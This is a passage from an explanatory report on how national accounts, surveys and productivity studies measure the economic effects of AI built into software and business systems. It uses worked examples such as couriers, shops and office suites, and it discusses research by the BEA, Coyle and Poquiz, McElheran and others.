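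The saving is modest because the researchers compared the new model with a working fraud check. The model would look far more valuable compared with no check at all, since thieves would soon discover that the bank approved everything, but no bank would run that experiment. They instead replayed old payments through the new model, which can't show how thieves would respond to it. A bank that wants live evidence can let through a small random sample of the payments its model would block, then count how many turn out to be genuine.

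Many banks buy their AI and may not be able to run such tests themselves. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 86 percent of them used AI. Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the firms' AI systems and 53 percent of those the firms rated as highly material, roughly the ones that matter most to the business. In 2024 the shares were 33 and 35 percent, although the regulators caution that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparisons.

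Firms know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that 24 percent of respondents had deep knowledge of their suppliers' systems, compared with 77 percent for their own. Most relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. UK financial firms are heavily regulated and employ staff to manage such risks, so a shop probably knows far less about its payment company's model.

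The 39 percent does not measure embedded AI alone. It presumably includes chatbots that firms bought knowingly, since generative AI made up 56 percent of all reported systems, and it leaves out any AI that firms haven't noticed inside other software. A count of systems is also a poor guide to their value, because a fraud model that checks every payment counts the same as a tool that summarises meetings. Wraight notes that highly material systems fell from 16 percent of the total in 2024 to 7 percent in 2026, even though their number rose. If the two surveys are comparable, the total number of systems must have more than doubled, mostly through less important ones.

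### Why the gains do not add up to a national total

Adding up company figures such as Netflix's $1 billion and UPS's $300 million to $400 million would not give a reliable national total, because some of what one company gains comes at the expense of others. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe good recommendations as a way to stop members leaving for "an alternative entertainment option". If a subscriber stays with Netflix instead of moving to a rival at the same price, Netflix's extra revenue is the rival's lost revenue. Similarly, a bank that improves its fraud check may send thieves to a bank with a weaker one.

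Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that new algorithms at Netflix often increase viewing in one part of the service only by taking it from other parts. Netflix can detect this because it also measures total viewing. It has no such figures for its rivals' customers, so its experiments can't show how much of a gain came from rivals.

Savings on fuel and drivers' time are more clearly gains for the whole economy, but they are easy to count twice. If the courier passes its savings on through lower prices, they also appear as lower delivery costs at the shop. If the shop then cuts the price of shoes, they appear again in its customers' budgets. Adding up all three would count the same saving three times, while looking only at the courier's profit could miss it completely. GDP is calculated in a way that avoids this double counting, but simply adding up the savings that companies report does not avoid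 it.

Companies also choose which results to publish. ORION's figures became widely known partly because it won a prize for successful projects, and a company whose routing system lost money would probably not have entered. Publishing only the best results can exaggerate gains even when every test is honest. Netflix sometimes finds that a new algorithm appears to keep more subscribers even though they don't watch more. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt write that these gains usually disappear when Netflix repeats the test. A company that published such a result without repeating the test would usually be reporting a gain that was due to chance.

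Finally, the estimates use different baselines. ORION's savings are relative to an earlier UPS system, the bank's are relative to its existing fraud check, and Netflix's $1 billion seems to be relative to a list of popular titles. Adding them up would not show what the economy would lose without AI, or what it gained from AI in any particular period.

An invented example shows how far off a total could be. Suppose that in one year, company reports contain four claims about new AI systems, while a second courier does not report a system that failed. The last column compares each result with what would have happened if firms had kept their older technology.

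| System | Published gain | Gain to the economy | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe shop's recommender | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million was profit taken from other shops |
| Courier's route planner | $6 million | $6 million | None |
| Shoe shop's cheaper delivery | $4 million | $0 | The courier's saving already includes it |
| Bank's fraud model | $5 million | $1 million | The old model would have saved $4 million |
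| Second courier's planner | Not published | −$3 million | It cost more than it saved |
| **Total** | **$25 million** | **$6 million** | |

The published gains add up to more than four times the real gain, although none of the companies has said anything false. The total could also be too low, because most firms that use AI publish nothing about what it earns or saves them. It would also leave out any benefit to customers that doesn't affect a company's revenue or costs.

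Experiments on whole markets would avoid some of these problems. Researchers could give the new planner to every courier in randomly chosen towns and compare prices, costs and the number of deliveries with those in other towns. Business that one courier took from another in the same town would cancel out, and the results would include price cuts. But rival couriers would have to agree to take part, and nobody could keep a planner's failure secret.

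## How GDP statistics record embedded AI

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates US GDP using tables with thousands of product categories, none of which contains only AI. Highfill and colleagues write that the value of AI is "inherently embedded in the value of the software". The BEA can measure spending on a product that contains AI, but not how much of that spending paid for the AI.

### How the BEA records AI

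The BEA doesn't treat AI as a type of asset. It records software according to how a firm gets it and how long the firm uses it. Suppose four couriers start using similar route planners, all made in the United States.

| How the courier gets its planner | How the BEA records it | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a licence for several years | Purchased software (investment) | Adds the price |
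| Pays for three months' access | Intermediate input | None, because the price of deliveries has to cover it |
| Has its own staff write the program | Own-account software (investment) | Adds the cost of writing it |
| Has its own staff research a new routing method | Research and development (investment) | Adds the cost of the research |

GDP statistics can record one project under several entries. In an example from Highfill and colleagues, a telephone company develops its own AI customer service program, and the BEA records $50 of research and $50 of own-account software. If many couriers replaced their long licences with short subscriptions, recorded software investment would fall even if they kept using the same planning software. Trends in software investment are therefore a poor guide to firms' use of AI.

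AI is easiest to separate out in official data on research. A National Science Foundation survey found that 2,590 US companies spent money on AI research in 2019, but the foundation hasn't asked about AI consistently since then. Highfill and colleagues warn that changing government surveys to isolate AI production would take many years.

### The 2025 System of National Accounts

The 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook for GDP, classifies AI as a separate type of software. A country that follows it can publish a figure for AI within its software investment. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that statisticians would still have to work out what AI assets are worth, how their prices change and how quickly they lose value.

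The economist Carol Corrado is harsher about the new category, calling it "next to useless" in *Review of “Making AI Count”* (2025) because companies have already built generative AI into older products such as Google Search and Microsoft Office. If most of an office suite's functions are old ones, a new AI assistant arguably makes it a better office suite, not AI software. An AI plug-in sold separately could count as AI software, but only until a larger company buys it and adds it to a suite. If a $20 plug-in becomes part of a $100 suite, which then costs $120, recorded spending on AI software falls from $20 to zero, although customers have the same features and pay the same total. The category could still be useful for AI programs that firms buy separately, but it will miss most embedded AI.

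The SNA also recommends counting data as an asset, and unlike relabelling software, this can raise GDP. If a courier pays staff to collect and prepare records of past journeys, the cost counts as investment. Coyle and Poquiz object that the value of such data depends on the AI that firms train on it, so cost may be a poor measure of that value. Corrado thinks this matters little for national totals, because firms use data for many purposes and the totals combine data of many ages. Either way, the accounts would count the journey records as data without showing that they helped train a route planner.

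Countries can be slow to update their classifications. Corrado notes that the North American industry classification, introduced in 1997, still groups software publishers with publishers of newspapers, books and magazines.

### An office suite that costs $10 more

Suppose a software company adds a writing assistant to its office suite and raises the annual price from $100 to $110. If statisticians treat the increase as inflation, their price index rises by 10 percent and real output per subscription stays at $100 (110 / 1.10). If they treat it as payment for better quality, the index doesn't change and real output rises to $110.

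This decision affects real GDP directly when a household buys the subscription, because that is a final purchase. A business's subscription is an intermediate input. Suppose the online shop from the earlier examples pays the extra $10 out of its profit and sells the same number of shoes at the same prices. The table shows the changes in real terms.

| Buyer | What is measured | Treated as inflation | Treated as quality |
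|---|---|---|---|
| Household | Real GDP | No change | +$10 |
| Shop | Software company's real value added | No change | +$10 |
| Shop | Shop's real value added | No change | −$10 |
| Shop | Real GDP | No change | No change |

When the shop is the buyer, real GDP is the same whether statisticians treat the price increase as inflation or as higher quality. The choice only moves growth from one industry to another. Treating the increase as quality makes the software company look more productive and the shop less productive, since the shop now uses more software to sell the same shoes. If the assistant helps the shop sell more shoes, the extra sales enter GDP under both treatments. But if the shop bought a licence for several years, the purchase would count as investment, and the choice would affect real GDP just as it does for a household.

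The argument that bad price indexes hide AI's contribution to GDP is therefore stronger for consumer software and long-term licences than for short business subscriptions. It is also stronger when AI improves a product without raising its price.

Statisticians often track the price of the same product over time, but a suite with a new assistant is no longer the same product. They can instead use a hedonic method, which compares many versions of a product to estimate how much buyers pay for each feature. Suppose a suite's price rises from $100 to $110 when it gains an assistant, and similar suites now sell for $110 with an assistant and $103 without one. The assistant accounts for $7 of the increase and inflation for $3, so real output is about $106.80 (110 / 1.03).

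Coyle and Poquiz doubt that hedonic methods will work well for AI. Statisticians mostly use them for products such as cars, whose features are easy to observe and fairly stable, while improvements in AI are intangible and rapid. Corrado is more hopeful, because software with different mixes of AI features gives price researchers the variety they need. That variety may not last, because once every office suite includes an assistant, researchers will have no current price for a suite without one.

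Highfill and colleagues note that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) already adjusts the official packaged-software price index for changes in quality. It is unclear how well this adjustment captures new AI features. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen, and think this may partly reflect added AI. They find that price increases for software and for goods that data centres need have been large enough to raise headline inflation. If software prices rose partly because the products improved, official figures may overstate inflation and understate real consumer spending.

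Quality adjustments for AI can be very large. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, estimates that "AI GDP", its measure of the AI sector's quality-adjusted output, grew by more than 2,500 percent, or at least 26-fold, in each of 2024 and 2025 because of more data centres, more efficient chips and better algorithms. These growth rates describe the production of AI and would be misleading if applied to an office suite, because an assistant with 26 times as much effective computing power doesn't make an email 26 times as useful.

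Embedded AI can also make prices harder to measure. Coyle and Poquiz warn that price indexes work poorly when companies use AI to charge each customer a different price. Suppose a shop's AI software raises the average personal discount from 5 to 10 percent on shoes with a list price of $100. The average price customers pay falls from $95 to $90. If the shop sells the same number of shoes and statisticians record only the list price, its real sales will seem to fall by about 5 percent.

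### A courier that builds its own route planner

Suppose a courier pays its programmers $100 to build a routing model, which reduces its fuel bill by $40 the following year. The courier's other costs and delivery income stay the same.

| | Before | Year of building | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from deliveries | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Own-account software | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Fuel | −$200 | −$200 | −$160 |
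| Other purchased inputs | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |
| **Value added** | **$700** | **$800** | **$740** |

The courier's value added rises by $100 in the year it builds the model, before the model has saved any fuel. The $100 is what the programmers' work cost, not an estimate of the model's usefulness. A rival that spent $100 on a planner that failed would generally add the same amount to investment. If the programmers used an AI code generator to build the same model for $60, recorded investment would be only $60. Coyle and Poquiz expect this problem to grow as AI makes software, designs and films at almost no cost, because cost will no longer be a good guide to their value.

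In the following year the courier's value added is $40 higher than before it built the model, but GDP may not be. If the fuel it no longer buys was imported, imports fall by $40 and GDP rises by $40. If a domestic refinery made the fuel from domestic oil and now sells $40 less, the oil industry loses as much value added as the courier gains. GDP then rises only if somebody else uses the fuel, or if the labour and equipment that made it are used to produce something else. UPS expected its ORION route planner to save $300 million to $400 million a year. Even if that forecast was accurate, it does not measure how much ORION adds to GDP.

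Efficiency can even reduce measured output. Coyle and Poquiz note that statisticians often value public services by what they cost to provide. If a city's refuse trucks used the same planner and saved $40 of fuel, the service's recorded output could fall by $40, even though the crews emptied just as many bins. If a chatbot answers a medical question that would otherwise have needed a paid appointment, that appointment no longer counts towards GDP. The patient may be better off, but GDP doesn't capture that benefit because it measures production rather than welfare.

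### A free search engine that adds AI answers

The third example is a free search engine that earns all its money from advertising. Suppose it starts showing AI answers above its results and rents $10 of extra computing power from another domestic company. In one version, its advertising revenue stays the same. In the other, people who get an answer straight away click on fewer adverts, so shops spend $5 less on advertising.

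| | Before | AI answers, same advertising | AI answers, less advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising revenue | $100 | $100 | $95 |
| Computing and other purchased inputs | −$30 | −$40 | −$40 |
| **Search company's value added** | **$70** | **$60** | **$55** |

If shops sell the same goods at the same prices, GDP is the same in both versions, whether the new answers are excellent or wrong. The search company pays the computing company $10 more, and any advertising revenue it loses is money the shops save.

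A better price index wouldn't solve this problem, because the search company earns its revenue from advertisers and its price index covers adverts. Users pay nothing, so there is no price to adjust for the quality of the answers they get.

GDP would rise if the search company bought domestically made servers to produce the AI answers, because servers count as investment. The increase would reflect the company's spending, but GDP would still not include the benefit to users.

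### Following AI from one industry to another

Coyle and Poquiz argue that official statistics don't adequately show how AI services flow between industries. They consider this the main problem, and say even perfect price indexes would not solve it. Statisticians track ordinary inputs with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. These tables could show how much the delivery industry spends on software, but not how much of that software is AI or how much anyone uses it.

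Suppose an online shop and a law firm each buy the $110 office suite, and statisticians correctly count the AI assistant as an improvement worth $10. The tables then show that each firm used $110 of software at last year's prices, even if the lawyers use the assistant for every contract and nobody at the shop has ever opened it. If the lawyers also use a search engine's AI answers for research, the tables show no purchase because the answers are free.

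AI can also change how a firm works without changing much of what it buys. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with steam power. Input-output tables from the Industrial Revolution would have shown rising sales of steam engines and cotton but not the change to factory production. Measuring that change would have required counting new factories and urban textile workers. As a first step, they want statistical agencies to collect data on the AI services that firms buy.

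Corrado agrees that the tables will need updating, but doubts that this is as urgent as Coyle and Poquiz suggest. She considers it equally urgent to update capital flow tables, which record each industry's investment in software and other assets. She also defends total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that measured inputs don't explain. Coyle and Poquiz complain that TFP doesn't show how a technology raises efficiency. Corrado replies that TFP will still capture the cost reductions from AI, as it did with earlier technologies.

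In the courier example, both sides are partly right. The courier made the same deliveries with $40 less fuel, so its TFP should rise even if no statistician knows about the routing model. But TFP alone can't show that the model caused the increase.

Capital flow tables would help only with software that counts as investment, so they would include the courier's own model but not a planner that it rents for three months at a time. Input-output tables should include the rented planner as a purchase by the courier, but wouldn't list the courier's own model as an AI service. To track embedded AI, statisticians would need both kinds of table and information from software makers on which products contain AI.

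### AI spending that counts as a running cost

The economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson are more concerned about AI spending that doesn't count as investment at all. Brookings' *Counting AI* sets out their argument that building models, preparing data, collecting useful prompts and reorganising work around AI can benefit a firm for years, as a machine does. They say national accounts nevertheless treat most of this work as a running cost. Since the costs come first and the benefits later, productivity can appear to fall before it rises, a pattern economists call the J-curve. Makridis and Brynjolfsson cite earlier research that found official data missed about $800 billion a year of US business spending on intangible assets as of 2003.

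Their argument is weaker for building models than for reorganising work. The BEA already counts the courier's $100 model as investment, and since the 2003 estimate it has begun to count research as well. Countries that adopt the 2025 SNA will add the cost of preparing data. Spending on reorganisation would still not count. Suppose the courier also pays a consultant $50 to retrain its dispatchers and redesign its delivery rounds. This is an intermediate input, so the courier's value added in the year it builds the model is $750 instead of $800. If statisticians treated the $50 as investment, GDP would be $50 higher that year. Economists would also attribute part of the later fuel saving to this investment, leaving less of the saving in TFP.

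Deciding how much of this spending to count is hard because much training and many meetings have no lasting effect. Makridis and Brynjolfsson also want improved accounts to include hidden costs, such as new security weaknesses and harm to copyright holders. A full correction might therefore raise AI's measured contribution by less than their argument about investment implies.

Revising national accounts takes years, but a proposed Generative AI Intensity Index would provide a quicker measure. AI companies already count the tokens their models process. The index would convert these counts, and the use of other models such as image generators, into a common unit. The companies would report totals by industry and region, without identifying individual customers, under standards set by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Unlike adoption rates, the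 index would measure how intensively AI is used.

The index would work much better for chatbots than for embedded AI. It would probably assign the shop's tokens to the software industry instead of retail, unless the maker of the office suite also reported its customers' use. It would normally leave out fraud models, because they don't generate text or images. Token counts are also a poor measure of value, since a long, useless answer uses more tokens than a short, correct one.

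In the longer term, Makridis and Brynjolfsson want national accounts to record AI as a service that firms use in production. If an insurer handles claims with its own AI model, the accounts would record that service much as they record legal services. They would also record the service that the courier's routing model provides, but statisticians would have to estimate a price because nobody sold it.

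### Data centres and new official figures

The most visible part of AI in GDP is data-centre construction, where Carollo and colleagues report a sharp increase in investment. According to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026), AI-related developments could be driving about a third of US growth. Any such estimate depends heavily on how it treats imports, because the boom relies on imported servers and other equipment, according to the Cato Institute. If a company spends $100 on building a data centre, including $70 on imported servers, investment rises by $100 but GDP rises by only $30. Data-centre investment is also a poor guide to embedded AI, because a data centre can run chatbots, office assistants or software with no AI, and a courier's route planner may not need a new data centre.

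The Annual Integrated Economic Survey (AIES), which is mandatory for businesses, has one AI question, a new item called "AI technologies expenses", according to the Census Bureau's *Content Changes Between the 2024 and 2025 AIES*. The bureau's *AIES Supporting Statement A* describes this as its first attempt to measure AI spending in dollars. The bureau expected about 305,000 businesses to take part in the survey as a whole and planned to collect answers from spring to September 2026.

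The bureau has not yet published results. It plans to do so in May 2027, 17 months after the end of the year they cover, but they may come later. The survey's first main release, announced in the Census Bureau's *A More Timely, Comprehensive Look at the Economy* (2026), covered 2023 and came out more than two years after that year ended.

The 2025 survey also drops the question about software investment. The BEA's chief economist, Dennis Fixler, encouraged the Census Bureau to keep the items it was removing, but the bureau wanted to reduce the work for businesses. The survey will therefore have no software investment figure to compare with its new AI figure. *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, had suggested an AI question that covered purchases, subscriptions and the cost of building AI in-house.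 Some businesses may read the word "expenses" more narrowly and leave out AI that they treat as investment.

The question also can't reliably separate AI features from the products that contain them. The Foundation for American Innovation warned that AI and other software would become harder to tell apart as companies add machine learning to existing products. The survey accepts estimates and doesn't require businesses to keep extra records. A firm that pays $110 for the office suite could report AI expenses of $0 because AI isn't listed on the bill, $10 because that was the price increase, or $110 because the product contains AI.

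In June 2026 Vipin Arora, the director of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), announced that the bureau would publish later that year experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy. The statistics estimate how much producing AI contributes to the economy, through activities such as building data centres, developing algorithms and using energy (Arora, 2026). In late November the BEA had not published them and still listed them as planned for 2026, now under the name "SI economy".

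Highfill and colleagues describe satellite accounts as one way to produce such figures. A satellite account measures a part of the economy that is spread over several industries. The BEA already has one for the digital economy, which it put at 10.0 percent of GDP in 2022. For AI, the BEA would choose the relevant product categories, then estimate how much of each is AI. Since official data mix AI with other products, it would probably need figures from private data firms or the financial reports of companies such as the AI chipmaker Nvidia.

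The BEA could also use official data on jobs, as it has to divide up product categories in earlier satellite accounts. If data scientists and similar workers received 8 percent of the office suite company's payroll, the BEA might count 8 percent of the suite's price, or $8.80, as AI. This would roughly estimate the AI's share of the cost of making the suite. The estimate would not depend on how much customers value or use the assistant, and the $8.80 would count as AI production by the software company even if the law firm used the assistant all day.

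## Estimates of AI's effect on productivity and growth

The BEA's planned figures would estimate how much producing AI adds to GDP, but not how much more other industries produce because they use AI. Economists have three main ways to estimate that increase, and each relies on an outside source of information about where firms use AI.

Some studies compare firms that say in surveys that they use AI with firms that say they don't. Industry growth accounting splits each industry's growth into the contributions of labour, capital, purchased inputs and total factor productivity (TFP). Researchers have to add a measure of AI to this, usually the share of firms in each industry that told the Census Bureau they use it. The task-based method multiplies AI's saving on a task by the share of the economy's work made up of such tasks. The savings figures come from experiments or workers' own estimates,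 and the share comes from surveys, chatbot logs or judgements about what AI can do. Embedded AI can be missing from all of these sources.

### How hidden users shrink the measured effect

Suppose AI raises productivity by *b* at every firm that uses it. Suppose also that every firm that reports using AI does use it, and that a share *h* of the firms that report no AI use it too, because it is built into their software or equipment. Firms that report using AI and firms that don't are otherwise alike.

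AI has made the reported users *b* more productive. It has also made the reported non-users *hb* more productive on average, because a share *h* of them gained *b* and the rest gained nothing. A researcher who compares the groups therefore finds:

measured gap = b − hb = b(1 − h)

The productivity gap between reported AI users and reported non-users equals AI's true effect if nobody uses AI unknowingly, but it is zero if every reported non-user uses AI without knowing it, however much AI helps.

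The error grows when the researcher estimates a total for the economy. With *p* as the share of firms that report using AI, the two totals are:

estimated total = p × b(1 − h)

true total = b × [p + (1 − p)h]

The BTOS rate in the winter of 2025–26 was 18 percent. If the true effect of AI were 5 percent and 40 percent of reported non-users had hidden AI (both numbers are invented), the measured gap between reported users and non-users would be 3 percent. The estimated total would then be 0.54 percent. But about 51 percent of firms would actually be using AI, so the true total would be 2.54 percent, nearly five times the estimate. Of the missing 2 percentage points, 1.64 would be the hidden users' own gains, and the other 0.36 would be missing because the comparison understates the reported users' gains.

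This result depends heavily on the assumption that hidden AI helps as much as AI that firms know about. The table shows the same calculation with a much smaller effect for users of hidden AI.

| | Hidden users gain 5% | Hidden users gain 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| Estimated total | 0.54% | 0.83% |
| True total | 2.54% | 1.23% |

Firms give the same survey answers in both columns, but in the second the true total is only about one and a half times the estimate. Nobody knows which column is closer to reality. A firm that chose an AI tool presumably had a use for it, while a feature that came with a software update may go unused. But a retailer's embedded reordering model may raise productivity more than the chatbot its staff use. If hidden users gained more than 12.5 percent, firms that report using AI would look less productive than those that report no use, even though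 AI had helped both groups.

The calculation also treats firms as equal in size and assumes that the two groups differ only in their use of AI. But large and well-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI and would probably be more productive anyway. This raises the measured gap, while hidden use lowers it, so a gap of 3 percent could be too high or too low.

### Early losses in American factories

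The most detailed comparison of this kind covers American manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau on a mandatory survey of factories for 2021. The survey covered about 28,500 plants, and 22.8 percent of them used some AI, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

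The survey asked about AI in two ways, which allows a rare estimate of how many users a narrower survey would miss. One set of questions listed technologies such as machine vision. The other asked whether the plant used AI in business functions such as equipment maintenance and sales forecasting. Counting only technologies, as an earlier Census survey did, would have put the adoption rate at 13 percent. Of every 100 plants, 87 would have counted as non-users, but about 10 of those reported using AI under the fuller set of questions. That makes *h* at least 11 percent for the narrower survey, enough to reduce the estimate of a true 5 percent effect to about 4.4 percent.

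The real share could be much higher, because managers can't report AI they don't know about. McElheran and colleagues doubt that the fuller survey missed many users. They argue that managers who recognise predictive analytics, the older statistical kind of forecasting, would also recognise AI, and nearly 65 percent of plants reported using predictive analytics. This argument is only partly convincing, because a manager can know that software makes forecasts without knowing whether its model learns, which is how this survey distinguishes AI from predictive analytics.

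Plants that used more AI added more value. But after the researchers controlled for size, industry, capital, management practices and other digital technology, plants with AI use one standard deviation (a common measure of how much plants typically differ) higher had 1.33 percent lower TFP. Hidden use is unlikely to explain this loss because, by the formula above, it shrinks negative effects towards zero just as it does positive ones.

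The researchers made another estimate in case plants that used AI differed from other plants in ways the data didn't capture. Plants that did not name a lack of AI expertise as a barrier tended to use more AI. Comparing plants with and without this barrier shows AI's effect if the expertise affects productivity only through AI use. Nobody can test that assumption directly. By this method, the same difference in AI use lowered TFP by about 44 percent. McElheran and colleagues say the figure applies only to plants whose use of AI depended on having the expertise, not to digitally advanced plants that would have adopted it anyway. A loss that large is hard to believe for factories in general, so the estimate is better evidence that the early effect was negative than of its size.

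The data also suggest why productivity fell. Plants that used more AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. If AI speeds up one stage of production, for example, goods can pile up before the next stage until the plant adjusts that stage too. Older plants suffered most of the losses. Many of them dropped structured management practices that had been useful, such as tracking production targets and regularly reviewing performance. This accounts for about half of the older plants' fall in TFP.

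Early adopters later grew faster. Among younger plants, AI use that was one standard deviation higher was associated with roughly 2 percent more growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment, while employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent. These figures leave out firms that closed, so they probably overstate how well adopters did on average. The researchers also don't know when each plant adopted AI, so they can't tell how long the losses lasted.

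### Why productivity can dip before it rises

Early losses followed by faster growth fit the productivity J-curve. McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip in factories mainly to real disruption, as plants produce less while they adjust. The economist Chad Syverson, who helped develop the J-curve idea, emphasises a measurement problem in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group (2026).

Suppose a courier company's 100 employees deliver 10,000 parcels a day. For a year, ten of them stop delivering to redesign the routes for a new AI planner, so deliveries fall to 9,000 a day and measured output per worker drops by 10 percent. If the same ten people had built a new depot, statisticians would have counted the depot as investment, and measured output need not have fallen. Statisticians don't count the redesigned routes, so they understate productivity.

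The next year all 100 employees are back on the road and deliver 10,600 parcels a day. Part of the increase is a return on the redesign, like the return on a new depot. But because the accounts never recorded the redesign as capital, the whole increase counts as TFP, which is now too high. Syverson and two co-authors found that for earlier technologies the period of understatement could last well over a decade and the accumulated error could exceed 10 percent.

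The J-curve means that weak productivity growth today is compatible with large gains later. The hypothesis is hard to disprove, because a technology that never raised productivity would look much the same in its first years. Early productivity losses therefore aren't enough to show that gains will follow. The later growth of the early-adopting factories is better evidence, although it predates generative AI.

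The J-curve probably applies less to embedded AI. "AI isn't plug-and-play," McElheran says in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, but AI that arrives in a software update comes close. If a courier already follows computed routes and its supplier adds a learned model of traffic, nobody has to redesign the rounds. Any dip in productivity should therefore be small, which leaves less reason to forecast a large delayed gain.

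### What the national accounts show about AI-intensive industries

In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) recall that economists using growth accounting took about 13 years to find the effect of computers after Robert Solow, an economist, remarked in 1987 that computers were absent from the productivity statistics. By the early 2000s, economists agreed that producing and investing in information technology had accounted for over a quarter of US growth since the mid-1990s. This was possible partly because statisticians had begun to count software as investment and had improved the price indexes for computers. AI has no separate entries in the accounts, so Highfill and Samuels looked for its effects indirectly.

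Their data come from an account of output, inputs and TFP by industry that the BEA (2026) produces with the Bureau of Labor Statistics. They ranked 19 broad sectors by the share of firms that reported using or testing AI in 2020–22 and classed the top quarter as AI-intensive. These were information, professional services, education, real estate and rental, and the management of companies. They then compared growth in 61 narrower industries before 2022 with growth in 2022 and 2023.

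TFP growth in the AI-intensive industries rose from 0.75 to 2.01 percent a year, while in the other industries it fell from 0.47 to −0.41 percent. Highfill and Samuels estimate the effect associated with AI as the difference between these two changes, about 2.1 percentage points a year. About two-fifths of that difference comes from the fall in TFP growth in industries that used less AI, and anything other than AI that hurt those industries in 2022 and 2023 would have raised the estimate.

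The table shows where the difference in TFP came from, and the results when the ranking uses AI reports from 2016–18 instead. Figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Change in the gap between AI-intensive and other industries, in percentage points a year | Ranked by use in 2020–22 | Ranked by use in 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of labour | **−0.76** | **−0.86** |
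| Contribution of purchased inputs | **−1.65** | −1.02 |
| Contribution of capital | −0.46 | −0.42 |
| TFP | **+2.15** | +0.91 |
| Output (sum of the above) | −0.72 | −1.39 |

Output grew faster in the AI-intensive industries than in the others both before 2022 (4.0 against 1.0 percent a year) and in 2022 and 2023 (5.3 against 3.0 percent), but the gap did not widen. Their TFP improved relative to the other industries because their use of labour and purchased inputs, particularly services, grew less than earlier trends implied. This is consistent with AI replacing some work that firms used to pay for. But Highfill and Samuels warn that any input the accounts fail to measure also ends up in TFP, and that AI is often free or bundled with other products. If a law firm cancels a paid transcription service because its office suite now transcribes meetings for free, its purchased inputs fall and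 its TFP rises.

With the earlier ranking, the TFP difference falls by more than half and could easily be due to chance. The paper presents this version as a test of a different assumption about when AI spread, with a focus on early adopters. But the two lists of five AI-intensive sectors differ only in that the earlier one has finance where the later one has education. The result is fragile because it depends so much on that one sector.

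Finance dropped out of the top quarter even though it uses fraud models heavily. Its drop coincided with a rise in "don't know" answers across all sectors, from 6.7 percent of firms for 2016–18 to 24.6 percent for 2020–22. Highfill and Samuels count these firms as not using AI, so a sector's rank could reflect how much its respondents know about their software as well as how much AI it uses.

The low rate of reported AI use is another reason to doubt that it produced the whole 2.1 points. A sector could reach the top quarter in 2022 with only about 7 percent of its firms reporting AI. Even if those firms produced a fifth of the sector's output, their TFP would have had to grow by nearly 11 extra points a year to explain the difference. Either many other firms had AI that they didn't report, or something other than AI use contributed to the difference. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022.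 The information sector also contains many of the companies that make AI and other software, so its growth partly reflects producing technology rather than using it. Highfill and Samuels did not separate producers from users, and they call their results preliminary.

### Slower price rises in the same industries

In a second paper, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) use the same industries and years to look at prices. Their starting point is an accounting identity:

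growth in output price = growth in input prices, weighted by cost shares − TFP growth

If the prices a courier company pays for labor, fuel and other inputs rise by 4 percent, but it raises its delivery prices by only 1 percent and keeps the same profit margin, it must have become about 3 percent more efficient.

After 2021, output prices rose by about 2.3 percent a year in AI-intensive industries and 5.6 percent in other industries. After adjusting for earlier differences, Highfill and Samuels estimate that price growth was about 2 percentage points lower in AI-intensive industries. Labour and materials costs also added less to these industries' prices, and labour's share of their costs fell relative to other industries. The price results are broadly the same under the 2018 ranking, which makes them more robust than the TFP result.

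However, slower price growth does not independently confirm the productivity gain, because both findings rely largely on the same data. If a price index rises too slowly, real output and TFP look too high. These averages also weight every industry equally, regardless of size, so they can't show what happened to overall inflation. In August 2026 the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* described lower inflation due to AI as "possible, not yet evident".

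Asking firms what they want from AI doesn't establish its effect on productivity and growth either. According to TechInformed, a July 2026 BEA working paper found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries.

### From savings on tasks to the whole economy

The task-based method avoids comparing users with non-users. The economist Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) is the best-known example. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

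productivity gain ≈ share of all costs spent on affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI helps with tasks that make up 5 percent of costs and makes them 20 percent cheaper, productivity rises by about 1 percent. The same saving on tasks that make up 0.5 percent of costs would add only 0.1 percent, so a large saving found in an experiment can have a tiny effect on the economy.

A survey of workers can replace both numbers with an estimate of the hours AI saves. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) uses workers' answers from November 2024 to estimate "potential productivity gains" this way. Fortune (2026) reports a St. Louis Fed estimate that generative AI had raised productivity by 1.1 percent by late 2024 compared with 2022. Overall productivity grew by 1.6 percent in 2023 and 2.3 percent in 2024, or about 3.9 percent in total,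 so generative AI would account for more than a quarter of the growth. Fortune calls the 1.1 percent modest by comparison, but more than a quarter is a large share for a technology that most workers weren't using.

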